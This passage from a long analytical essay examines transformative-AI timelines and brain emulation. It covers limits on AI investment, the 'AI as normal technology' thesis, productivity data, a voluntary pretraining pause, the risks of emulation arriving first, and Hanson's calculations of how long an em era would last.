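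### When spending can no longer double

Growth in computation has driven AI progress, but the spending behind it cannot keep rising at its present rate. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. If spending kept doubling every year, it would reach $12 trillion in 2030 and $49 trillion in 2032, more than the US economy now produces in a year. Growth in spending therefore has to slow within about five years, even if every investment pays off.

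It could slow sooner. Bernstein told his fellow economists that the industry had invested more than $1 trillion since 2024 and planned to invest about $6 trillion through 2030. He estimated that it would need $2–3 trillion in revenue to justify this spending, seven to ten times its current revenue, and thought a bubble probable. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once led the White House Council of Economic Advisers, would not rule out a bubble, but he did not much trust his own judgement, recalling that he had called Tesla a bubble in 2017.

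If AI has not transformed the economy before spending slows, the remaining progress will take longer, and how much longer depends on how fast algorithms improve. Effective computation has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year. If spending grows only as fast as the economy while computation keeps getting cheaper, both at the rates in the worked example based on Cotra's model, algorithms might still improve threefold a year. But if Erdil is right that new algorithms depend on growing computation, algorithmic progress would slow as growth in computation does. For that case, the table assumes that both slow in the same proportion.

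| Increase in effective computation still needed | At the recent pace | Spending slows, algorithms don't | Both slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 3 years | 5 years | 12 years |
| A millionfold | 6 years | 10 years | 24 years |
| A trillionfold | 12 years | 20 years | 48 years |

A slowdown in spending can thus lengthen a forecast from years to decades, but much less easily to a century. Cotra's most demanding anchor, the 10^41 FLOP of evolution, is 10 to 12 orders of magnitude above the equivalent computation of a 2026 model, so it is about half a century away even in the slowest column. For it to be a century away, the shortfall would have to be a factor of about 10^25, or chips would have to stop getting cheaper, which they eventually will. Training computation might also be the wrong measure, if AI lacks something that more computation cannot supply, as Hanson supposes.

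### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that change will be slow even if AI's abilities keep improving. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed the economy. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent.

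Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method from building products with it and from getting people to use those products. Narayanan's slides based on the essay use programming as an example. The language model is the invention, and the AI code editor is the product. Early adopters then use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. People change how they work only after that, in this case by expecting software to fit each user's needs exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages, which benchmarks don't measure, run decades behind the first wherever mistakes have serious consequences, because institutions and regulators limit how fast anyone can safely change.

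Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology give a modern example, published by the technology publisher O'Reilly. Instead of selling one large program to many companies, developers might work with each client and generate software for a particular team on the spot. Companies would have to rethink what business software is, which could take decades however fast AI improves.

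The argument is strong for hospitals, courts and power grids, but weaker for new companies, which can organise themselves around AI from the start, and for software that can already use the same documents, email and programs as an office worker. It is weakest for AI research itself. A few AI companies can adopt their own models within days, without having to persuade a regulator or hospital board, and if this makes the models much better, the slow sectors will eventually adopt AI far more capable than today's. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that AI research also depends on contact with the real world, and Epoch AI's results lend this some support. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply written a year later, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, but the essay could be popular for that reason and still be right.

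Narayanan and Kapoor have not treated new models as a reason to change their minds. GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, which brought their essay new readers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called this strange, because one product release should not change anyone's view of AI's future. It is sensible to be cautious about any single release, but a theory that no series of releases could change would be of little use for forecasting.

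### What the productivity figures show

Before language models arrived, Hanson and Keller Scholl looked for signs that automation was speeding up. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. The job features that best predicted automation stayed the same over those twenty years, and Hanson and Scholl found no sign of a jump in the amount of automation. Jobs that became more automated did not see predictable changes in pay or employment. The study is a useful baseline because people were announcing an automation revolution then too, but its data end in 2019.

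More recent figures show at most a small effect. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, sees signs that AI has begun to raise productivity but calls them "debatable and not large". He also estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% together with the rise in share prices. These gains come from spending on AI, so they would be the same even if the data centres were useless. They are small because US companies import about three quarters of what they buy for the buildout.

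*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, similarly concludes that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. The paper is based mostly on work finished in June. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* finds that the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their existing workers and equipment.

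Others think the gains have started. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported the argument that productivity is following a J-curve. Firms that adopt a new technology first spend time and money reorganising, which lowers their measured productivity, and benefit only later. Furman's own account of US firms fits this fairly well. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, he said that some firms have become less productive while they work out how to use AI, most have hardly started, and perhaps 10% have made large gains. He thought firms were using only a small part of what existing models can do.

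Even so, Furman expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. After fifty years at the higher rate, output per hour would be about 63% greater than it would otherwise have been. This would be very good for an economy, but it would not be transformative AI. He doubts that better models will change this, partly because most people may not need them. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), he compares them to cars that can do 500 miles an hour, which matter to racing drivers and hardly anyone else. The comparison works for a tool that already does what its user wants, but less well for an AI worker whose output an employer still has to check and repair, because the last improvement is the one that lets the employer stop checking.

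Productivity figures are also a poor early warning. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) write in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that new general-purpose technologies have usually become more capable and less expensive first, then firms have invested in and adopted them, and only then have productivity and employment changed. Today's weak figures are therefore consistent with Furman's forecast, but also with a much larger change a few years away.

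### A six-week pause

AI companies have begun to slow some of their work. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

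That is about one day gained for every seventeen days of delay. Some loss is unavoidable when only one company waits, because its competitors carry on and its own researchers can keep looking for better algorithms to use in January. At the same rate, ten such pauses would gain less than a month, so voluntary delays like this are no reason to expect transformative AI to arrive decades later. A long halt enforced by every government would be a reason, but it would need a political agreement that does not exist. Forecasts of fast progress would not apply during such a halt, but the halt would not show that they were mistaken.

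### Telling years, decades and a century apart

The best argument that transformative AI is decades away is that AI may still lack research judgement and physical skill when investment levels off around 2030. If it does, and if progress in algorithms slows along with growth in computing power, Erdil's dates in the 2040s and 2050s become quite likely. Slow adoption could also delay the economic change by decades, even if AI can do nearly all mental work by 2030.

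Forecasting a century requires stronger assumptions than forecasting decades. Erdil mentions that the economist William Nordhaus thinks AI may need more than 100 years to surpass people at nearly everything, and that extending the trend in labour's share of US income would also give a century or longer. But that share would fall noticeably only after machines had replaced a great many workers, so the trend would change little until shortly before a rapid transformation. If AI spreads like a normal technology, the transformation could continue into the next century, since the industrial revolution also took several generations. But this argument gives no reason to think that AI will need that long to acquire the abilities that make the transformation possible.

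| What to watch until about 2030 | Points to years | Points to decades |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's tasks | Staff accept most of the results, including research, without correcting them | Scores rise, but people still have to supply the judgement |
| AI industry revenue | Keeps doubling at least once a year beyond $2 trillion | Each doubling takes much longer than the last |
| Algorithms once spending slows | Keep improving about threefold a year | Slow down with the supply of chips |
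| Robots | Learn unfamiliar household and workshop tasks within days | Need separate engineering for each task |
| US productivity growth | Rises above 5% a year | Stays near 2.5% |

The earliest evidence should come from revenue and Epoch AI's tasks, and the latest from productivity. None of it would establish by 2030 that transformative AI is a century away. A wait that long would become plausible only if AI's abilities stopped improving for many years while researchers had plenty of computation and the best existing AI to help them.

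## Could emulation still come first?

Progress towards either human-level AI or brain emulation could bring the other forward, but most forecasts give them separate dates without accounting for this. Engineers may learn enough about the brain from emulation research to build human-level AI before anyone completes an emulation, and AI that can do research may complete an emulation decades earlier than forecast.

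Suppose, for illustration, that AI arrives in 2035 and that emulation would take until 2070 without its help. Separate forecasts would put them 35 years apart, but if AI finishes the remaining research in two years, emulation could arrive in 2037. Now suppose Hanson is right that conventional AI is very far off, and it arrives in 2200, while emulation would arrive in 2080. If brain research produces neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI in 2070, emulation still comes second. Hanson's scenario therefore requires both kinds of AI to arrive after emulation.

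### Neuromorphic AI as a by-product

Bostrom thought AI would probably arrive first even if emulation research went quickly. *From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes the reason he gave in *Superintelligence*, which was "the possibility of neuromorphic AIs based on partial emulations". An emulation works only if its builders get every important part of the brain right, whereas engineers building neuromorphic AI can copy the parts they understand and use their own methods for the rest.

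*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares AI built from scratch, neuromorphic AI and emulation. Neuromorphic AI and emulation both depend on computers and neuroscience, but neuromorphic AI needs more understanding of concepts and emulation needs more knowledge of details. It is hard to fund research into one kind of knowledge without getting some of the other. Salamon made the same point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She thought extra funding could probably do the most for computational neuroscience, the most likely bottleneck, but that better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would all speed up brain-like AI too.

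Participants in a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, took this worry seriously enough to advise against speeding up emulation. In their view, the deciding factor was that faster emulation research would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and so lower the chance of a good outcome. They called this only their best guess so far.

A later LessWrong post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, describes how the by-product might appear. Researchers would emulate a mouse before a human. An AI company could then make the model of the mouse's cortex many times larger and train it like one of its own networks. A team that lacked data on human neurons might also fill the gaps with machine learning. Its model might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then drift away from human behaviour as its inhuman learning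 rules took effect. According to the post, solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, and a research programme is much more likely to stop in that range.

Some people want brain models mainly for what they could contribute to other computing. Schons recommends using them to study how nature solves computing problems and applying those solutions elsewhere. In June 2026, Deutscher's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* described the largest investment of this kind so far. Flourish is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small repeating circuits in the brain's outer layer, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*. The company expects a full artificial counterpart of the human brain to take seven to ten years. Long before that, it plans to sell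 a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, which would let AI models keep learning while in use.

### Does copying a brain reveal how it thinks?

Emulation's defenders reply that copying needs little theory. One commenter on the LessWrong post observed that developers can inspect every signal inside a language model, yet this has not brought them closer to a theory of intelligence. A scanned brain could be just as hard to interpret. This is Hanson's comparison with porting software, used to argue that emulation research is fairly safe.

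Another commenter thought copying a brain without understanding it was impractical. Even the fastest modern computer cannot simulate every transistor in the 1972 Pong machine at normal speed. Engineers instead run old games by working out what the chip does, and brain emulation researchers may have to do the same with neurons. If so, they will discover much of what AI developers want to know.

Whether emulation could still come first probably depends on which part of the brain researchers are studying. A wiring map records much of what an animal has learned, but much less about how it learns. AI developers already have language models that are very good at applying existing knowledge, so they would gain more from the rules by which neurons change with experience. Emulation researchers need those rules too. Once somebody publishes them, an AI company could try them in its own networks within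 weeks, while emulation researchers would still have to scan a human brain and check the result. On this reasoning, the danger comes fairly late in emulation research, but early enough for neuromorphic AI to arrive before emulation.

A 2026 memo on LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that $100 million of emulation funding would bring AI forward by only about 0.8 days. It assumes that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million would add about 7% to a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year. The memo's low and high inputs give 0.2 and 4 days.

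The 3% comes partly from a list of the main advances in deep learning, few of which owed much to neuroscience. That record is weak evidence about emulation research, because neuroscientists had no detailed account of how brains learn for anyone to borrow. An average also hides the most important possibility, a small chance of a large speedup. If $100 million had a 1% chance of uncovering a learning rule that brought AI forward by five years, the expected effect would be 18 days. By the memo's arithmetic, however, Flourish's $500 million would bring AI forward by only about four days, even though Flourish is deliberately looking for the brain's algorithms. An extra $100 million for scanning brains would probably add little to that.

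The by-product argument also matters less than it did in 2011. If conventional AI reaches human level around 2030, brain research has too little time to change the date much. The argument matters again if conventional AI stalls or governments halt it, which is also when emulation is most likely to come first.

### The year that advanced AI could not skip

If AI arrives first, it could do the thinking, write the software and correct the traced neurons for emulation research. According to the memo, three steps that depend on chemistry and living cells would remain even for a superintelligent AI. They have to happen roughly in order, because a mouse emulation can't test anything until researchers have a model of how neurons behave, and nobody should destroy a human brain before the method works on a mouse.

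| Step | Time | What sets the pace | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons work and change | 3–12 months | Neurons grown in a dish take 1–3 months to mature | Molecular simulation, or cells grown in advance |
| Testing on mice | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks or months | Scanning several mice at once |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | Several weeks of chemical treatment, then imaging | More microscopes |

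The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo rounds the best case down to about six months but describes more than a year as more realistic.

Finding the rules has the widest range and the most room for improvement. In the memo's best case, researchers grow one batch of neurons to derive the rules and another to check them. If simulation helps little, they need three or four batches. Simulating the molecules in a synapse now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a physical experiment, but a superintelligent AI might find much cheaper methods. Laboratories could also keep mature neurons ready, which would remove much of the wait between batches, but they could not speed up changes that take days or weeks in a living cell.

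Microscopes would hardly delay the mouse tests, because a mouse brain is small enough for about 80 fast microscopes to image in a month. The delay would come from discovering errors in the model. Scanning several mice in different ways would reveal some errors sooner, but each correction would still need freshly prepared brains. A careful team would also want to run tests on monkeys, which the table leaves out.

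The human scan is mainly a manufacturing problem. Finishing in three months would take about 64,000 fast microscopes, four times as many as finishing in a year. The microscopes would cost about $16 billion at today's prices. Manufacturers now make a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year, and they would have to increase production more than a hundredfold while researchers were still working on neurons and mice. AI could design the factories, but somebody would still have to build them. The fast microscopes are also not yet sharp enough.

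These estimates also leave little time to check whether the finished em learns normally. According to the memo, the first ems would probably run at no more than about five times human speed, because thousands of chips must exchange signals at every step of the simulation. At that speed, watching an em for one subjective year would take about ten weeks, and ten subjective years would take two years. A first emulation about a year after superintelligent AI is therefore plausible if everything goes well, but an em that an employer could trust with a long career would take longer.

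If AI arrives soon and somebody still wants ems, emulation should come much earlier than forecasts such as Metaculus's 2073. That would not make Hanson's em economy any more likely, because an AI that can solve neuroscience can also do most of the mental work employers would buy ems to do.

### One dangerous transition or two

Whether to pursue emulation first depends on whether it would make the arrival of AI safer. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubted that it would. AI built from scratch can ultimately become more powerful than any emulation because the brain's design doesn't limit it. People who built emulations first would therefore face the dangers of a society of emulations and later those of AI. If they built AI first and survived, emulation would add little danger because something more powerful would already be in control.

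The argument can be written as a comparison of risks. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if people build advanced AI without ems, *e* the chance that the arrival of ems causes one, and *b* the chance of catastrophe when AI follows ems. Emulation first is safer only if

1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*) < *a*

If *a* were 20% and *e* were 5%, *b* would have to be below about 16%. Ems would have to make the later arrival of AI at least a fifth less dangerous to offset the risk they added.

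Bostrom thought brain emulations might make the later arrival of AI safer. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his book, lists his reasons. Emulations would already be fast and numerous when AI arrived, so AI would have less of an advantage over them, and the smaller gap in ability should make it easier to control. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead of its rivals to develop AI without racing them.

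He was less convinced that ems would be inherently safe. People understand human behaviour better than that of an unfamiliar AI, but this understanding doesn't extend to modified human minds. Ems might inherit human values, but a copy accurate enough to work might still fail to preserve them, and humans often treat one another badly anyway. He concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk of the first transition, but its effect on the total risk was unclear.

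Eth makes the opposing case. He thinks people would try to upload individuals who were unusually intelligent and ethical, and that those ems would be the best team to work on AI safety, more likely to succeed than biological humans. He also argues that a flawed em is less dangerous than a flawed AI, because billions of human-level minds already exist and none has taken over the world. He admits that his case would be weaker in the economy Hanson describes, where employers would select ems for profit rather than ethics and fierce competition might lead firms to neglect safety.

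Salamon also thought emulation would probably help, mainly by giving a careful leader more time. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building an atomic bomb. If a country had a similar lead in emulation and its ems ran 1,000 times as fast as humans, the ems would have about 4,000 subjective years to work on AI safety. Salamon (2011) reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that, in an informal poll at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the vast majority of workshop participants agreed that emulation offered a safer way to reach advanced AI.

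The extra time shrinks if early ems are slow. At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives twenty subjective years. That would still be useful, but a company could get the same amount of work at far lower cost by hiring five people for every em. According to the memo, ems also might not be more trustworthy than AI systems that engineers have designed, inspected and tested, because slightly wrong learning rules could produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

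Eth draws a curve in which AI becomes harder to align as it gets more like a brain, because brains are messy, and then much safer once it copies a brain closely enough to include human values. He places a generic human emulation between neuromorphic AI and a copy of a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, so they may lack some of the safety that makes emulation attractive.

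### Speeding up emulation on purpose

Interest in emulation as a safety measure revived when forecasts for AI moved earlier. In May 2023 about thirty researchers met in Oxfordshire to consider whether they could speed up work on emulation. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulations as software that would be aligned with humans because it came directly from human brains. The plan required that AI not arrive extremely soon, and that a concerted effort could bring emulation much sooner without creating other serious risks. One speaker, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, suggested that uploading a human brain within five years was possible.

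That would mean 2028, and as of 2026 nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The requirement about AI's arrival date has also become harder to meet, because some forecasters now expect AI to replace human researchers in 2027. The workshop's participants also noted the old worry that insights into human cognition might speed up AI, so they had not settled the dispute of 2011.

Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, recommends emulation research in case AI is late. He starts from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that AI's growth must slow in the early 2030s. Koene thinks that if AI has not reached human level by the time a computer cluster costs $100 billion to $1 trillion, further scaling will not be worth the money. Developers would then need new ideas, which might well come from the brain. People who start emulation research now would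 have those ideas ready.

This is a reasonable hedge for someone who wants human-level AI by any route, but a poor way to get emulation first, because the ideas would lead to neuromorphic AI. Koene wants researchers to study how different parts of the brain combine their methods, which is the knowledge that critics of emulation research would prefer to keep from AI developers.

Some researchers have therefore looked for work that helps emulation more than it helps AI. Eth favours nanoscale probes, tiny sensors that could record activity inside living neurons. He thinks emulation probably needs them, whereas neuromorphic AI might not. But no such probes existed when he wrote, and they would also reveal a lot about how neurons learn. The commenter who brought up Pong favours wiring maps of whole brains. He argues that small studies have already measured most of what such a map would show about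 the cortex, so AI developers would learn little from it. Safety researchers could learn more, about the deeper regions that produce drives such as compassion. His proposal seems safer than Eth's, but maps alone will not produce an emulation.

### What emulation would need to arrive first

Emulation could still come first if governments stopped AI development for long enough. The halt would have to begin before AI could do most mental work, and it would have to cover neuromorphic AI while allowing neuroscience to continue. The table is based on a hypothetical halt that begins in 2028 and has the same chance of collapsing every year.

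| Chance of collapse each year | Lasts until 2048 | Lasts until 2073 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 40% |
| 5% | 36% | 10% |
| 10% | 12% | 1% |

The two dates match Schons's optimistic forecast for a first human emulation and the Metaculus median. For Hanson's era to begin, the halt would have to last even longer, until ems became cheap. The wait might be shorter than these dates suggest if the agreement let people use existing AI systems to trace neurons and design experiments.

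A halt would also be awkward to combine with emulation. The memo estimates that one em would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the chips that companies now use for AI, and inspectors would have to watch those same chips. A halt that stopped chips from improving would keep ems expensive. Supporters of emulation on LessWrong suggest funding it once AI research is banned, but the post replies that emulation research is a kind of AI research and would erode the ban by producing new algorithms. The memo gives a 10% chance that world politics would permit a halt even if emulations proved useful for safety.

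Without a halt to AI development, emulation could come first only if AI stalled while neuroscience received far more money. The memo puts spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Foresight Institute's *Foresight’s 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) lists $5 million a year in grants for neurotechnology that might make AI safer, and a $1 million prize for simplified emulations. An annual sum equal to 5% of what the five largest US technology companies invested in 2025 would give the field $19 billion a year, several hundred times its current funding. The field could not spend the money well at first, because it has few researchers and new laboratories take years to build. Over ten or twenty years, though, funding on this scale could bring a human emulation much closer.

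The investors would also have to want emulations. After a stall in AI, a company would probably look for the quickest way to turn brain research into a product, as Flourish is doing. Emulation would come first only if partial knowledge of the brain were nearly useless to AI developers. Hanson's view that intelligence consists of a great many separate tools implies this, because borrowing a few of them would add little to a machine's abilities. But if the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, as the defender of wiring maps believes, partial knowledge would be useful to them. The success of large networks trained on text is evidence that general learning methods work, though it does not show that brains use one.

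Emulation could also come first in a narrow sense that would lend little support to Hanson's forecast. The strict survey definition of human-level AI includes physical work. AI might become excellent at neuroscience, and help complete a human emulation, before robots could do physical jobs such as plumbing and so before the definition was met. But software would already do most mental work by then. Salamon raised a similar possibility, in which a partly developed AI produces an emulation that then helps build better AI.

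## If emulations came first, how long would their era last?

Critics told Hanson that even if emulations came first, conventional AI would follow within hours, so the emulation era would be too short to matter. He answered with a calculation that measures AI progress in doublings of the economy instead of years.

Economies now grow mainly through innovation, so Hanson assumes that each doubling of output reflects a roughly fixed amount of innovation. If AI keeps pace with other fields, it also advances by a fixed amount per doubling. His informal survey of researchers put human-level AI two to four centuries away. At the current rate of one doubling every 15 years, the midpoint of three centuries is 20 doublings. If emulations arrive when conventional AI is halfway to human level, ten doublings remain, and an emulation economy that doubles every month would complete them in ten months. Hanson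 expects AI to be less than halfway by then, which would make the era longer.

At 1,000 times human speed, an em would experience ten months as about 830 years. Hanson estimates the experienced time at ten centuries or more, because he expects ems to run fast enough to fit a career of at least a century into each doubling of the economy.

### The same sum with a shorter distance left

Hanson's calculation can be written as

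*E* = (*Y* / 15) × *D*

where *E* is the length of the era, *Y* is how many years conventional AI still needs at today's pace when ems arrive, and *D* is the doubling time of the em economy. With *D* at one month, each remaining year of AI research takes two days.

| AI progress left when ems arrive | Doublings | Length of era | As an em experiences it | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
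| 150 years | 10 | 10 months | 830 years | 1,000-fold |
| 50 years | 3.3 | 100 days | 280 years | 10-fold |
| 25 years | 1.7 | 51 days | 140 years | 3.2-fold |
| 10 years | 0.7 | 20 days | 55 years | 1.6-fold |
| 2 years | 0.1 | 4 days | 11 years | 1.1-fold |

If conventional AI is ten years off, the era is shorter than one of the century-long careers Hanson describes. The economy grows by only 60% in those 20 days, so ems could hardly have displaced most workers. Even 20 days may be too long an estimate, because the formula assumes that the economy starts doubling monthly as soon as ems arrive. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting the change to faster growth to take roughly a decade. AI that was ten years away would probably arrive before that change was complete.

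The forecast of a long era therefore depends on the estimate that conventional AI would take centuries. If ems become cheap in 2116, the answers of 5 to 10% in Hanson's survey, which put conventional AI between 2192 and 2392, give an era of 5 to 18 months. The answers of the eight veterans in the 2016 survey implied 2162, which gives three months. The median for everyone in that survey implied 2056, before ems become cheap, so there would be no em era.

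The doubling time matters less. Hanson bases it partly on how long machine shops and factories take to produce machines equivalent to their own. *Book Review* quotes him as putting this at one to three months. At three months per doubling, ten doublings take two and a half years. Computer hardware could be slower. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that hardware improvements usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. If the em economy doubled only once a year, Hanson's ten doublings would take a decade. But a ten-year gap would still be two thirds of a doubling, too little for a new kind of economy to develop.

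Hanson also considers whether AI would keep pace with other fields. Researchers could inspect and experiment on ems' brain circuits, which might help them build conventional AI. He doubts that this would even double the pace of AI progress, because learning to program by reading someone else's tangled code is very hard. If it did, five doublings would remain.

Other effects would lengthen the era. Hanson expects innovation to matter less to ems, because their economy can also grow by making more ems. If half its growth comes from making more ems, ten doublings' worth of innovation takes twenty doublings of output, or twenty months at one doubling a month. This fits the "year or two" he gives in *A Post-Em-Era Hint*. Twenty doublings also require the economy to grow a millionfold without running short of energy, materials or space.

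### A million researchers at a million times human speed

The objection that AI would follow within hours assumes that enormous numbers of ems would work on it. In Hanson's version, the world has had about a thousand average AI researchers at any one time. Once ems are cheap, somebody runs a million of them, each a hundred times as good as an average researcher and a million times as fast. Research effort becomes a hundred billion times greater, so three centuries of work at the earlier rate takes a tenth of a second.

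The most important of Hanson's four replies is that very fast ems are expensive. An em running at a million times human speed costs at least a million times as much to run as one at human speed, so a million of them cost at least as much as a trillion human-speed ems. An economy that started with a million human-speed ems would need twenty doublings to afford that, even if every em worked on AI, and most of the era would be over by then.

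He also argues that fast ems would speed up research in every field that does not depend heavily on slow physical processes, so AI would gain little on the rest of the economy and the number of doublings would hardly change. This reply has weakened since 2016. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. But AI research still has some physical limits. Training a leading model can take three months, which would feel like 250,000 years to an em running at a million times human speed.

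His third point is that nobody can reliably pick researchers who are a hundred times better than average. Some people publish far more papers than others, but luck and choice of topic explain part of the difference. Copies of a star researcher would probably do much worse on new problems than the original's record suggests.

Finally, Hanson expects diminishing returns to research. He says that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research, and that where economists have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress rises roughly with the square root of their number. If it rose in proportion, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster, but there is little evidence that they do.

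Even under the square-root rule, a hundred billion times the effort would bring 316,000 times the progress, enough to finish three centuries of work in just over eight hours, so the rule alone does not defeat the objection. Hanson's case depends mostly on fast ems being expensive, and that argument holds only for the early part of the era. An economy that doubles monthly grows 180 times as fast as today's. By the square-root rule, AI research would outpace it if the field had about 32,000 times as many researchers, or 32 million human-speed ems in place of a thousand people. Hanson expects trillions of ems within a few years, so employers could easily spare 32 million if they thought AI was worth building.

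He could still argue that formal research produces little of the innovation that matters. That is plausible for farming or retailing, where people learn a lot by doing the work, but much less so for AI, where research teams at a few companies have made many of the main recent advances.

McCluskey thought Hanson had overlooked how smart ems would be. In *AGI Timelines* he cites the economist Garett Jones, who suggests that a 40-point rise in average IQ makes a country 50% more productive. AI researchers probably benefit more from intelligence than truck drivers do, so McCluskey found it fairly plausible that smarter ems would more than double the pace of AI progress. He expected further gains if the ems working on AI ran unusually fast, or if training data became cheap to create.

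The step from 50% to more than double is a guess, but the direction seems right, because Hanson himself expects employers to copy only exceptionally able people. Doubling the pace would cut a ten-month era to five months, which a typical em would experience as about 400 years. To cut the ten months to 20 days, cleverer ems would have to speed up AI fifteenfold relative to other fields. McCluskey's objection therefore changes the answer much less than replacing 150 years with ten does.

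### Returns to research effort in AI

Economists now have estimates for AI itself. They usually describe progress with the equation

*dA/dt* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of AI software and *E* is research effort. *λ* is below 1 when researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains. Hanson's square-root rule corresponds to a *λ* of 0.5. *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

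If AI systems did all the research, better software would add to the research workforce, which would improve the software again. Progress would then speed up if the ratio *λ*/*β*, called *r*, is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for *λ* and 0.32 for *β*, which gives an *r* of 1.25. Progress could therefore accelerate in that model, even though doubling the number of researchers would raise its pace by only 32%. Hanson may be right about diminishing returns, but they do not rule out acceleration.

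Chan and colleagues use newer estimates of *r*, which fall between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. The averages are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With those values, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half, assuming that AI does all the research and nothing else slows it down.

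These estimates are weak. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values below 1. A *λ* of 1.40 also implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers.

The feedback in these models would not help ems at first, because better AI software does not create more em researchers. Their number would depend on hardware and money until conventional AI could do research itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that when growth is steady, software improves at a rate proportional to the growth rate of research inputs. They cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two-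 to threefold a year and that the chip supply has grown 3.3-fold a year.

This relationship suggests that Hanson's formula makes AI arrive too soon when the gap is short. At threefold growth a year, research inputs double 1.6 times a year. If they grew with an em economy that doubled every month, they would double about 7.6 times as often. Ten years of AI progress would then take about 16 months, rather than the 20 days that Hanson's formula gives. Raising AI research's share of the economy a hundredfold would supply roughly four of those ten years of progress, and the rest would take about nine months. The calculation is rough, and it applies only once the economy is doubling monthly. If the change to that growth rate took a decade, AI research could continue at today's pace in the meantime and might finish first.

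A shortage of computing power could limit em researchers further. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated whether more research labour can make up for such a shortage. It can in their main model, but it hardly can in a model where experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. They had too little data to tell which model is right. Ems would worsen any shortage, because they would compete with AI experiments for chips.

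AI systems already contribute to AI research, though not yet enough to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a sustained acceleration would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of abilities to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. Chan and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work under only broad human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. A conventional AI still ten years from human level might therefore do much of its own research, and much of the work that employers would want ems for.

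### How many ems today's chips could run

Hanson's calculation starts when ems are cheap, and on current hardware they would be extremely expensive. The 2026 LessWrong memo estimates that one em would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end graphics processors like Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, and that the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million of these chips at the end of 2026. All of them together could run 1,000 to 4,000 ems. At 20,000 chips per em, 1% of them could run 20.

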